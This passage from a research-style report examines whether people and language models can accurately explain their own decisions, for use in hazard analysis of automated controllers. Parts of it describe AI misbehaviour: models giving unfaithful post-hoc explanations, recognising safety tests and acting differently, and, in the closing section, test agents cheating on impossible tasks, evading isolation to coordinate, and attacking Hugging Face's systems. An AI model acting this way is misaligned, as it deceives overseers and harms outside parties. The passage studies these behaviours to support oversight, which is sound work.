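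This last problem affects much of the older research on whether people know their own weights, a question that Reilly and Doherty (1992) examined in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, call the results of such tests mixed. They criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs every cue and adds up the weighted values. In their own experiments, only 40% of people did this.

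### People who knew their own weights

Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers inferred from the choices which weights and shortcuts each person had most probably used.

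They calculated the correlation between each person's nine stated weights and nine fitted weights. With only two cues, as in the chiller example, a correlation would mean nothing because any two points lie on a straight line. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the home studies.

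People were less accurate about how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. An analyst who wants to recover a control algorithm needs to know how the operator combines the attributes as well as their weights, because an operator who ignores everything except price will act differently from one who weighs price heavily against temperature.

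Other people then saw all of a participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. They did worse than the participants themselves, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This comparison is close to the stricter test of self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. In their own study of a job applicant, however, participants did no better than outsiders.

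The difference probably lies in what the researchers asked about. Morris and colleagues listed the nine attributes in every choice and again in the questionnaire, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers didn't think they were judging position, and nearly all of them denied its influence even when interviewers asked about it directly. An operator can probably say how much the electricity price mattered if it was on the screen, but may be unable to report an influence that never seemed like a consideration.

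Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no trait that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it. People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. An analyst therefore can't find the most accurate operators by asking who knows themselves well, and has to check each operator's stated weights against some of their decisions.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

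An analyst can similarly test a model's explanation by using it to predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to changed versions of the question. The experimenter runs the model on those versions and scores the predictions. If the explanation gives no basis for a prediction, the reader can decline to make one.

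In the earlier cooling-plant example, the model left the second chiller off and explained that the forecast showed cooler air within the hour.

| Change to the case | Reader's prediction | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the forecast | Starts the chiller | Leaves it off |
| Delete the instruction to keep costs down | Leaves it off | Starts the chiller |
| Lower the temperature by five degrees | Leaves it off | Leaves it off |
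| Report a fault in the first chiller | Cannot tell | Not scored |

The reader was right in one of three predictions. The paper calls this proportion the explanation's *precision*. It also measures *generality*, which is high if the explanation lets a reader predict the model's behaviour in many different cases. An explanation such as "I chose the best action on the available data" would never lead to a wrong prediction, but only because it lets the reader predict hardly anything.

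Readers could have made the one correct prediction in the table without the explanation, since anyone would expect a model to leave the chiller off in cooler weather. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) deals with this by having readers predict the model's behaviour before and after they see the explanation. The improvement is what the explanation contributed. The experiments used both humans and language models as readers. They also compared different ways of changing the questions, because easy changes can make any explanation look good.

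The method doesn't require anyone to know what happened inside the network, and a false explanation can still score well. Suppose the model responds only to price, but the reason given in its explanation is demand. If price and demand rise together in every test case, a reader who believes the explanation will still predict correctly. A hazard analyst could accept this until price and demand move differently, for example during a fuel shortage that raises prices while demand is low. Such unusual combinations cause many accidents, so an analyst needs to include them among the changed cases even if they are unlikely.

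### Models that state their own weights

If a model reports that space matters in a home, it may be repeating what most people think, so the answer is poor evidence that it can report the weights behind its own decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

They took two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and trained them further on the choices of 100 imaginary decision-makers. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat, and Thor for a refrigerator. Each decision-maker compared options on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score:

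score = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + ... + (weight 5 × attribute 5)

Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 of each decision-maker's choices but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and fitted weights to them by regression, as researchers do with people. The fitted weights closely matched the random ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned to choose in the intended way. In separate sessions, where the models could not see any of their choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

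| Comparison with the weights fitted to the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stated by the original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights stated after it learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights stated after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that ordinary assumptions about flats and refrigerators were almost no help, so the models must have learned something about their new preferences that they could put into words. But a correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights accounted for less than a third of the variation in the fitted ones, and an analyst who relied on them would often be wrong about a particular attribute.

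The researchers trained the models in self-report by showing them the correct weights for half of the decision-makers, then tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new decision-makers whose preferences they had not instilled through training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. In this second test, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test matters more to an analyst, because nobody will have instilled the preferences of a real controller.

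It is also the less secure result. The preferences were not random, so a model could do fairly well by guessing what people would expect Jean Valjean to want. Some of the improvement might also have come from learning to use the −100 to +100 scale. Comparing the models with an outsider, as Morris and colleagues did with people, would help settle this.

Plunkett and colleagues say that their trained models are about as accurate as people, and cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found in humans. The comparison is loose because the human figure averages correlations calculated within each person, while the model figure comes from 500 attributes across 100 kinds of decision. The human study also reported an average of 0.86 for one set of homes.

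They do not claim that the models introspect. Training the models to choose like Macbeth may have separately taught them to describe Macbeth's preferences. An earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, which this one builds on, leaves the same question open. They trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

If describing decisions is a separate skill from making them, the descriptions could stop matching the decisions when a developer updates one skill without the other. An analyst would have to compare stated and fitted weights again for each new version. Training a controller to explain itself also changes the controller, so the analyst should check that its decisions have stayed the same.

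### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own responses to a prompt without producing them. According to Plunkett and colleagues, each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models could predict it. This resembles the human result in which participants knew their own weights better than the people who studied their choices.

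Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model might predict its own response by working it out internally and then reporting the part the experimenter asked about. The prediction would be accurate but would reveal nothing about the reasons for the response. An analyst who can run the model would learn just as much by giving it the same prompt.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection. A model could predict itself better than another model can because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies, rather than because it has special access to its own workings. On this argument, the fairest comparison would be with a nearly identical model.

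Morris and colleagues faced a similar objection about people. Someone from Manhattan might know from general experience that people like them will put up with a small home, without any insight into their own choices. If so, observers with a similar background should have been better than other observers at working out a participant's weights, but they were not. This result makes the case for self-knowledge somewhat stronger for people than for models.

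The evidence that models have an advantage over outsiders in predicting their own behavior also comes from models trained for the task. The same 2025 paper reports that models needed this training before they showed strong signs of introspection, and the controller an analyst studies will probably not have had it.

More recent work examines whether models can report on their internal states at all. Several studies cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) test whether a model can detect that researchers have disturbed its internal activity, for example by adding random noise. In another of these studies, Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of introspection "content-agnostic". If that means a model can detect that something has changed but not what, the ability might one day help flag faults, but it would not help an analyst find out why the model left a chiller off.

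### Asking about cases that never occurred

A self-explanation is weaker evidence about the decision a model has just made than a trace is. On a hard task, the trace contains intermediate results that the model needs to reach its decision. Because the model writes the explanation after deciding, it can produce a fluent one regardless of what led to the action.

The model also explains its action from a transcript. If the transcript includes the reasoning trace, the explanation may only summarize it, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. If the software has removed the trace, the model has little more information than an outsider reading the same conversation.

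An analyst can try a version of the card trick on a model by editing the transcript. Suppose the model left the chiller off. The analyst changes the transcript to show that the model started it, then asks why. Johansson's participants could in principle remember the face they had chosen, but the model's only record of the event is the edited transcript, so a guided interview would have no memory to recover. If the model justifies the false action with as much detail and confidence as its real ones, the analyst should not treat detail or confidence as a sign of accuracy.

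Self-explanations are more useful for situations that have not happened. A trace covers one decision in one set of circumstances, but an analyst using STPA needs to know what a controller would do in many, including some the designers hope to avoid. A trace from a mild afternoon is unlikely to show what the model would do in a heatwave during a price spike, but the analyst can ask the model about that case.

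To learn what a person would have decided in a heatwave, an analyst may have no practical option but to ask. With a model, the analyst can usually add the heatwave to the input and observe the decision, so there is little point in asking about a single case. A broader question is more useful, such as "is there a temperature above which you would ignore the price?" There are far too many combinations of temperature, price and forecast to test them all, and the answer suggests which ones to try.

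Suppose the model's explanation is that the price doesn't affect its action above 28 degrees. The analyst can run the model at each degree from 26 to 31, with a high price and a low one. If the price still changes its action at 31 degrees, the stated rule is wrong. The analyst has also found conditions in which the model may fail to cool the building, without relying on its explanation. These runs should deliver the temperature and price in the same form as the real sensors, because a model may respond differently to a figure in a user's question than to one in a tool result.

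Asking about a list of specific cues may get better answers than an open "why?", since the people and models that reported their weights well were answering questions about named attributes. But the list can include only cues the analyst has already thought of, and answers about a named cue can still be wrong. The shoppers denied the effect of position when interviewers asked about it, and some of Nisbett and Wilson's students said the word pairs had influenced them in ways they had not. An analyst who wants both kinds of answer should ask the open question first, so that cues on the list, such as the price of electricity, don't affect the response.

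## Reports checked against independent records of the process

Suppose an operator says they checked the temperature before leaving a chiller off, but an eye tracker shows they never looked at the display. They may have remembered an earlier reading, but their account of what they did is wrong. To find this out, the analyst needs only a second record of the same process that doesn't depend on the operator's words, and doesn't have to plant a cause, alter the report or repeat the decision.

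### Second records for people

Each of the usual records covers only part of the process.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | Where a person looked, when and in what order | Whether they took in what was there |
| Response times | How long a decision took, and which cases take longer | What filled the time |
| Error patterns | Which cases a person gets wrong, and in what way | Which of several faults produced the error |
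| Search behaviour | Which information a person opened or asked for | How they used it, and what they already knew |

These records are most useful when they conflict with a specific claim. An operator who acted within half a second of an alarm can't have compared eight readings first, even if they report doing so. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same glances and delays would fit many different accounts.

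### People playing the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while trying ten problems each, with three minutes per problem. Another 60 people were not asked to talk.

Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a *search graph*. Each point is the set of numbers the player has left, and each line is an operation. From 1, 2, 4 and 6, a player who says "six times four" moves to 1, 2 and 24, and can finish by multiplying 24 by 2 − 1. Two of the researchers took over eight hours on average to code 50 transcripts by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable transcripts in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders less than they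 agreed with each other.

The group with no instruction to talk solved 53% of their problems, against 49% for people thinking aloud on the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance. People who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer on average. But the problems that took one group longest also took the other longest (a correlation of 0.95), and much the same problems were hard for both, so talking doesn't seem to have changed which problems people found difficult. This comparison cannot show whether any particular transcript is accurate.

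People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. According to the graphs, 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that people often failed because they did not consider division. A hazard analyst also needs to know whether an operator never thought of an option or considered it and rejected it, because the two failures need different remedies.

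Some players may have considered division without saying so. The coding model was also given each player's submitted answer and response time with the transcript, so it could have filled in steps that the player never mentioned. This makes the graphs less useful as a separate check on the answers. Wurgaft and colleagues also discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant, and players may have searched differently in those attempts.

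*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes another large collection, with 1,346 transcripts from 236 people and traces from 15 language models on the same 30 problems. Researchers can use it to compare how people and models describe their reasoning, but comparing two sets of reports cannot show whether either is accurate.

### Predicting a choice and explaining it

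The largest of these datasets, in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, pairs 44,038 transcripts with the speakers' choices between risky options. Language models given the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024) asked 72 students to make 19 choices between two options and to say their thoughts aloud before pressing a button. GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices when it had the transcripts and 51.1%, about chance level, when it had only the options. In a second experiment with 468 people, a version of Llama 2 reached 69.4% after training on 5% of the data.

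The transcripts clearly contain information about the choices, but some of it may just be speakers announcing what they chose. "I'll take the safe one" makes the choice easy to predict but gives no reason for it. The 2024 paper doesn't describe removing such statements. Even a stated reason could be a rationalisation of a choice the speaker had already made, and it would predict the button press just as well. An analyst usually knows what the operator did, and needs to know what caused it to work out what the operator would do in other circumstances.

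Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether think-aloud transcripts help identify the process behind people's choices. A language model wrote short programs that imitated each of 72 people, using either their choices alone or their choices and transcripts. The researchers then tested each program on ten choices the language model had not seen. Programs written with the transcripts fitted better for 59.7% of people.

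For 69.4% of people, the best program written with the transcripts also belonged to a different family from the best one written from choices alone. Many programs written from choices alone calculated the value of each option and compared the two values directly. With the transcripts, these were often replaced by programs that first transformed and combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. Several mechanisms can fit the same choices, and the transcripts helped to select among them. But a program that fits better can still work differently from the person. The paper also doesn't report how often the family changed between two runs on the same data, so some of the 69.4% may be due to chance.

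*Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* comes closer to checking a stated cause. Participants chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. They could judge each offer as a whole, or compare the amounts and then the delays. Language models rated which approach each transcript reflected. When people chose freely, the ratings captured individual differences that also appeared in models fitted to their choices. In a second experiment, researchers told people which approach to use, and the ratings shifted to match. This is good evidence that the transcripts reflect strategy, although some participants may just have repeated the language of their instructions.

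### Getting a second record from a model

Researchers can also check a language model's report against a record of its internal activity. At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can save all the activations, but they have to be interpreted before they can be compared with the report.

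The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise something in the activations. For the cooling plant, a researcher would save activations from many runs, label each run by whether the model started the second chiller, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new runs, the activations contain information about the decision, though the model may not use it.

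*Activation patching* tests whether it does:

1. Run the model on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin".
2. Run it on the same sentence with Oakland, which it completes with "Sacramento", and save the activations at one layer.
3. Run the Dallas sentence again, replacing the activations at that layer with the saved ones.
4. If the model now answers "Sacramento", the replaced activations carried information that determined the answer.

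Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made a more selective version of this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed only the activity that represented Texas and turned on the activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore identified the state as a step towards the capital, although they found that it also used a shortcut.

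To find those parts they used an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

1. Train a *replacement model*, which imitates parts of the original network using units called *features*. Only a few are active at a time, and people can label many of them, for example as "Texas".
2. Run a single prompt through it, and add corrections wherever its activity differs from the original's. Keep the original network's *attention* fixed, meaning how much each token draws on earlier ones.
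3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one: contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one.
4. Remove the minor features, group similar ones by hand and draw what remains.
5. Suppress or swap features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is needed because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer by different means.

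### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph showed two parallel paths instead. One estimated the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other found the exact last digit, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model combined the two to get 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process.

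The mismatch would matter if the model made a mistake, such as answering 85. A person using the schoolbook method gets 85 by forgetting to carry the 1. With the parallel method, the same error could come from a rough estimate of 88, since 85 is the nearest number ending in 5. An analyst who believed the model's explanation would look for a fault in the carrying step, which the graph doesn't contain.

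This was a self-explanation, so asking for it could not have affected the sum, whereas thinking aloud made people less accurate at mental addition.

Other explanations were better supported by records of the model's internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but features representing the condition were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders the model had also represented.

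In another case, the model suggested asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain. Its explanation compared heart failure with more acute conditions, but the graph did not make clear whether the model had actually weighed how likely each was.

We can't estimate from these cases how often explanations are wrong, because Lindsey and colleagues chose to present their successes. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

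### Reading the answer before the trace ends

Internal activity can also show when a model settles on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and tried to identify the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model judge whether the trace so far indicated an answer.

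On MMLU questions, which mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, well before the reader could tell the answer. On the harder GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast accuracy rose for the probe and for the reader, and took the difference. A difference near 0 means that accuracy rose at about the same rate for both.

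| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They call the traces on easy questions "performative", because the model keeps deliberating in text after it has become confident internally. The results fit the serial argument, although the 0.227 suggests that difficulty doesn't remove the gap for every model. Changes of mind in the text seemed more likely to reflect internal changes. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift, but the two did not reliably happen at the same moment.

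In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to look for the answer before the trace began. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.988 on whether a statement contained an anachronism and on whether behaviour was socially acceptable. On logical deduction, where most of the models needed the trace to do well, the probes scored between 0.688 and 0.878.

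Cox and colleagues then shifted the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote, which is called *steering*. The model often changed its answer and gave a reason, in one case falsely claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. This resembles the face experiment, in which people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, except that steering changes the decision itself.

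An early answer can still change. In the same study, giving the models a misleading trace reversed more than half of their correct answers on anachronisms, where the probes had been almost perfect. Steering rarely changed the answers of a model trained for reasoning, so the results for small chat models may not apply to reasoning models.

In this research, a tool call is the closest equivalent to a control action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could sometimes predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning trace.

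*Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that can decline to act, found the opposite timing. Probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the trace, no better than a prediction from the text alone (0.631), and 0.976 at the end. The paper notes that a probe applied after the reasoning may just be reading information copied from the written explanation. Agreement at that point therefore does not show that the stated reason existed beforehand.

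Decoding a model's answer early can show when the answer was fixed, but not what caused it. A probe might show that the cooling-plant model's answer, to leave the chiller off, was fixed before the model wrote about cooler air. The forecast was already in the prompt, so it could have affected the answer before the model wrote anything. An analyst would still need to rerun the case without the forecast to find out whether it did.

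### What a model could put into words

If a trace omits a factor, the model may have been unable to report it, or able to but did not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, offers a way to start separating these possibilities.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words a model's activations dispose it to say, either now or later. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words:

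J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in this layer)

Averaging over a thousand varied prompts separates a general readiness to say something from its use in one context. The lens produces a ranked list of words for each new case. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small part of the model's activity takes this form at any moment. When they suppressed that part, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. This resembles Ericsson and Simon's distinction between the thoughts people can report and the processing in between. The researchers themselves compare it to the theory of a "global workspace" in the brain, which makes a small selection of information available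 to many processes, but they don't claim that language models share the brain's architecture.

They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the related representations largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that what a model is ready to say can affect its behaviour.

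If a cost instruction influences the cooling-plant model through this reportable part, questioning might uncover it. If the instruction acts only through the rest of the network, a correct answer would probably be a guess. But a model may not report something even when it can. In safety tests, the lens sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model recognised the test. Suppressing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. Similarly, the cooling-plant model may act differently if it recognises that an analyst's heatwave is simulated.

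The lens is approximate. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss "peak electricity price". The lens's output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Limits of the second record

An eye tracker captures a small part of what a person does, while a saved run of a language model contains every activation. Those activations are hard to interpret, however, and the result can depend on the tool. Boppana and colleagues first tried simpler probes that read one token at a time, which performed near chance, but probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded on the same task. An analyst who had tried only the single-token probes might have concluded that the model had not yet decided.

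An attribution graph can show how a temperature reading contributed to a model's action, whereas an eye tracker shows only that an operator looked at the temperature. But because the method holds attention fixed, the graph can't explain why the model used that reading and not another, though later versions partly address this. The replacement model used to build the graph is also only a rough copy of the original. In tests on a small 18-layer network, using prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. Corrections make the outputs match on a particular prompt, but nobody can label what those corrections represent.

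Response times are less informative for models than for people. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long delay mostly reflects how much text the model wrote. But researchers can alter a model's internal state and observe the effect, which they can't do with an operator's beliefs. A large enough change disrupts the model regardless of what the change represents. Cox and colleagues found that large changes in random directions also reversed up to about half the answers, as random guessing would, so they counted only the effect beyond that as evidence.

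Almost all these methods require access to the model's parameters. Eye tracking requires only the operator's cooperation, but a company that uses a commercial model usually cannot inspect its activations and has to rely on the developer. Lindsey, Gurnee and their colleagues were studying their own employer's models. The exception is forced answering, which requires only a service that lets the analyst cut a trace short and ask for the answer. In tests by Boppana and colleagues, it revealed early answers about as well as the probes did.

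## Reports from working operators and deployed agents

Most of the people in these experiments were solving short problems that were new to them. An operator at work may have years of experience, watches several things at once, and can go many minutes without touching a control. An analyst can learn little from the operator's actions alone, and so depends more on what the operator says.

### Thinking aloud in a steelworks

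Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, studied the job of sharing electricity among five furnaces that melted steel. The works faced severe financial penalties if it used more than a set amount of power in any half-hour, but using less meant making less steel. Each furnace went through its own cycle of about five hours and needed much more power at some stages than at others. A controller who saw that consumption was too high could cut the supply to a furnace, which at some stages spoiled the steel, or wait if another furnace was about to finish a stage that used a lot of power.

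Experienced operators and university students did this job on a computer simulation. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, too few to show which readings had led to which actions. Measures of their control behaviour also showed little difference between the two groups. Bainbridge therefore asked them to think aloud.

Bainbridge divided the transcripts into phrases and sorted these into 11 types, such as the present rate of power use or a prediction about a furnace. About a dozen routines accounted for most of the phrases. But the operators said very little about strategy, meaning what made them switch from one routine to another. To find this out, she took all the points where an operator changed activity and searched by trial and error for the fewest variables that would account for the changes.

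The resulting rule had two branches. While power use was within limits, operators reviewed the furnaces and predicted the next big change in demand. When it went outside the limits, they first checked whether a change already coming would correct it. If not, they chose a furnace to adjust according to a set of priorities. In STPA's terms, the operators voiced much of their process model, but Bainbridge had to infer a good part of the control algorithm. Because she chose the variables to fit the transcripts, another analyst might have inferred a somewhat different rule. Operators starting up thermal power stations produced similar protocols, with many statements about what they knew of the plant and few about how they had worked it out.

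The transcripts still explained actions that a log could not. An operator might predict that a furnace would soon need more power and plan a cut for that moment. If another furnace then stopped drawing power, the cut would no longer be necessary, but the operator might make it anyway if they had not revised the prediction. The log would show a pointless action, and Bainbridge remarks that protocols can be the only source of explanations for actions like this.

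They also revealed gaps in attention. Sometimes the power reading changed significantly while an operator was reviewing the furnaces, and the operator mentioned it only after finishing the review, in words that suggested they had just noticed. They were evidently not watching the meter during the review. Other participants noticed the problem and worked out what to do, but had difficulty committing to it. Either difficulty could make a control action late, but the remedies would be quite different.

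Bainbridge did not treat the transcripts as complete or necessarily reliable, and she says the analysis has to assume that putting thoughts into words does not distort them. *Verbal protocol accuracy in fault diagnosis* describes a test of this assumption on a related job. People took considerably longer to diagnose faults when they thought aloud than when they worked silently, but their overall accuracy and strategy did not change. Their reports of their strategy were also more valid when given during the task than afterwards. These results favour thinking aloud for diagnosis when the extra time is acceptable.

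### Running a factory without being able to explain it

Bainbridge's operators at least talked about the quantities they were controlling. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied a case where skill and explanation seemed to separate altogether. Their participants learned to control computer simulations, the best known of which is a sugar factory. On each turn, the participant sets the size of the workforce and sees how much sugar the factory produces. The program uses a simple rule that it never reveals:

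new output = (2 × workforce) − previous output + a small random error

Workforce and output both run from 1 to 12, and the target is an output of 9. Suppose the output is 5. Ignoring random error, a workforce of 7 brings it to 9. If the participant then keeps the workforce at 7, as seems sensible, output falls back to 5. To stay at 9, they have to raise the workforce to 9. People can learn to make these corrections without discovering the formula.

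In three experiments, Berry and Broadbent measured how well people controlled the systems and how well they answered written questions about them afterwards. Practice improved people's control without improving their answers. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved control only when they also thought aloud while they worked. Thinking aloud without instruction improved neither. People who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly.

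Many psychologists took this as evidence of two separate kinds of learning, one of which people cannot put into words. Later experiments on the same kind of task suggest a more ordinary explanation for the last result. Someone who controls the factory well keeps it near the target and sees few other situations. The questions cover many situations, so a poor controller, who has seen more of them, can answer more. As this explanation predicts, the experiments found that better controllers had met fewer different changes of state, and that people who had met more answered more questions correctly.

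Either way, the result should worry hazard analysts, because a good operator may know least about the states they have kept the plant out of, which are the states an analyst most needs to ask about.

A questionnaire may also be the wrong test, because people who fail to answer an experimenter's questions may still know something useful that they could tell a colleague. Stanley and colleagues tested this in 1989 by having practised performers instruct newcomers. The instructions helped, although performers tended to get better at the task before they could explain it well. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) examines the same question using the sugar factory task, and discusses how hard it is to tell whether knowledge is explicit.

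Duncan and Praetorius (1987) propose a similar test for industry. They collected rules for diagnosing faults from what process operators said, and argue that training other people with these rules shows how much of the operators' knowledge the rules capture. They expected some loss, because experts have to put what they know into words and in sequence, which takes effort. The test is practical, but a rule can help trainees find faults even if the expert who stated it doesn't follow it, and the analyst wants to know what the expert does.

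### Asking experts about one incident

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the *critical decision method*, which they published in 1989, to get at the knowledge that experts leave out when they describe their work in general terms. Much of the early work was with commanders at fires. The interviewer asks for a real incident in which the expert's judgment made a difference, and works through it several times:

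1. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, with few interruptions.
2. The interviewer and expert arrange the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert made a decision or saw the situation differently.
3. The interviewer returns to each point and asks what the expert saw and heard, what they were trying to achieve, what else they could have done, and whether it reminded them of an earlier case.
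4. The interviewer changes the facts and asks what the expert would have done then, or what a less experienced person might have missed.

If Bainbridge's power controller had been interviewed this way about a cut that turned out to be unnecessary, the second and third passes could have brought out the prediction made ten minutes earlier. The questions overlap with the three that France wrote for STPA, but the timeline makes it harder for the expert to recite the manual. Fire commanders often reported that they recognised the kind of fire and knew what to do without comparing options. An interviewer who presses for alternatives may therefore get some that the commander never considered.

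The method has the usual weaknesses of retrospective reports. It also favours memorable incidents, so it may reveal little about routine decisions that cause trouble only when several other things go wrong.

Experts leave out more when they describe a procedure in general. Studies of surgeons and other specialists have found that they omit a substantial share of the steps when they explain a procedure they perform regularly, and that they are particularly likely to omit the decisions, which an analyst needs most. They probably do so because, as with other practised work, these steps and decisions no longer come to mind.

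Interviewing several experts helps, because they don't all forget the same things. If each expert independently left out a random 60% of the decisions, two experts would both miss 36% of them, and three would all miss about 22%. The real gain is probably smaller, because people who trained together and do the same job will have stopped thinking about many of the same steps. More interviews won't recover decisions that have become automatic for everyone, but watching the work can recover some of them. Umbers (1976), for example, used both observation and the engineers' own reports in a preliminary study of engineers who ran a gas grid.

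Analysts cannot interview a panel of colleagues to fill in what a language model's trace omits. Another model may decide differently, and resampling traces from the same model recovers only some of the omissions.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, language models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the models had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

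The models were working as *agents*, so they could run commands and react to the results. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those later joined the attack.

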